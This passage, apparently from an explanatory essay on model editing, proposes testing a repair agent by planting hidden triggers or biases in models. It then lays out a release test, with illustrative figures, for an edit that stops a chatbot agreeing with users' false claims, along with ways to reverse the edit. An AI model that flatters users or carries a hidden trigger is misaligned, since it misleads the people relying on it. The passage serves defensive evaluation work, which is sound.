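The agenda also warns that permanent changes can compound, and one doctor's mistaken correction would reach every later patient. It proposes keeping each correction as a question and answer that developers can reuse when they train the next model, which would help carry corrections over if that model is trained from an earlier copy.

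Barez suggests evaluating the system by planting known faults in models, such as a hidden trigger or a demographic bias, and checking whether the agent finds and removes them. Planted faults may be easier to isolate than natural ones, but they would show whether the agent had repaired the right thing.

### A release test for one edit

Suppose a developer wants an edit that stops a chatbot from agreeing with users' false claims. The developer should write the tests before computing the edit and keep the test cases out of both the search and the calculation. The numbers below are illustrative.

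| What to test | Cases | Release only if |
|---|---|---|
| False agreement | 300 each for a user's opinion, a professor's opinion, an objection after the answer, long conversations, tasks with tools, and every major language | The rate falls in every group |
| True corrections | 300 cases in which the user is right | Acceptance falls by less than 3 points |
| Open-ended writing | 500 ordinary requests | People who don't know which model is which find the edited one no worse |
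| Harmless requests that sound harmful | 300 | Refusals rise by less than 3 points |
| Other abilities | 2,000 questions each on mathematics, code and general knowledge | No score falls by more than 1 point |
| Later training | All of the above, after a trial run of the next training round | Most of the improvement remains |

Detecting small losses in ability requires many questions. Suppose an edit changes whether the model is right on 5% of questions, some from right to wrong and others from wrong to right. The margin of error on the change in its score is then about 1 point with 2,000 questions and 4 points with 100. The ability check that Anthropic's automated researchers had to pass would be too imprecise for deciding whether to release an edited model.

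The developer should also train a copy of the original model on the same examples, with as many tuning attempts and as much total working time as the edit received, including the time spent searching for components. LoRA with DPO would be a reasonable choice, with some ordinary text mixed in to protect other abilities. The fairest comparison adjusts both methods until they reduce general ability by the same amount, then checks which leaves less false agreement. A second copy with the same kind of edit in randomly chosen components would show whether the search helped. Combining training with the edit is also worth testing, since that usually did best in the multilingual experiments.

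Finally, the developer needs a way to reverse the edit. The safest way is to keep the original weights and store the edit in a separate file. For a projection edit that removes one direction $v$ from a matrix $W$, the file only has to contain $v$ and $v^{\top}W$, which is 8,192 numbers for a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix. The original matrix can't be recovered from the edited one alone, because the projection deletes the component of $W$'s output along $v$.

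Adding the deleted part back cleanly undoes an edit only if nothing else has changed since. Later edits and training start from the edited weights and may depend on them. The developer should therefore record every change in order, so that it can rebuild the model from the original without the faulty edit. Rehearsing the rebuild before release would show how long it takes. The developer can then release the edited model to a small share of users first, and withdraw it if failures reach a rate agreed in advance.
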